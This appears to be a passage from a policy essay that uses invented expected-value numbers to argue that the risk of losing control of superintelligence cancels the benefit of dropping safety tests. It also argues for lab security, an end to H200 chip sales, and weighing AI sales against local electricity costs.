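This is a fair reply, but the official then has to count the dangers of superintelligence along with its benefits. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence is near and decisive, and that in this case dropping a safety test would bring a benefit of 50 units. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 50 = 5. Suppose also that dropping the test in this case would raise the risk of losing control by five percentage points, and that losing control would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5, which cancels the benefit. Raising the 10% to 50% would multiply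 both the benefit and the harm by five, so they would still cancel out.

An official who relies on even a small chance of superintelligence should also support other measures that would matter if it came, such as strict security at the laboratories and an end to H200 sales. Those who oppose such measures are probably thinking about market share. One can reasonably argue for relaxing Pennsylvania's conditions so that American companies can sell more AI, but then the extra sales have to be weighed against local electricity bills.
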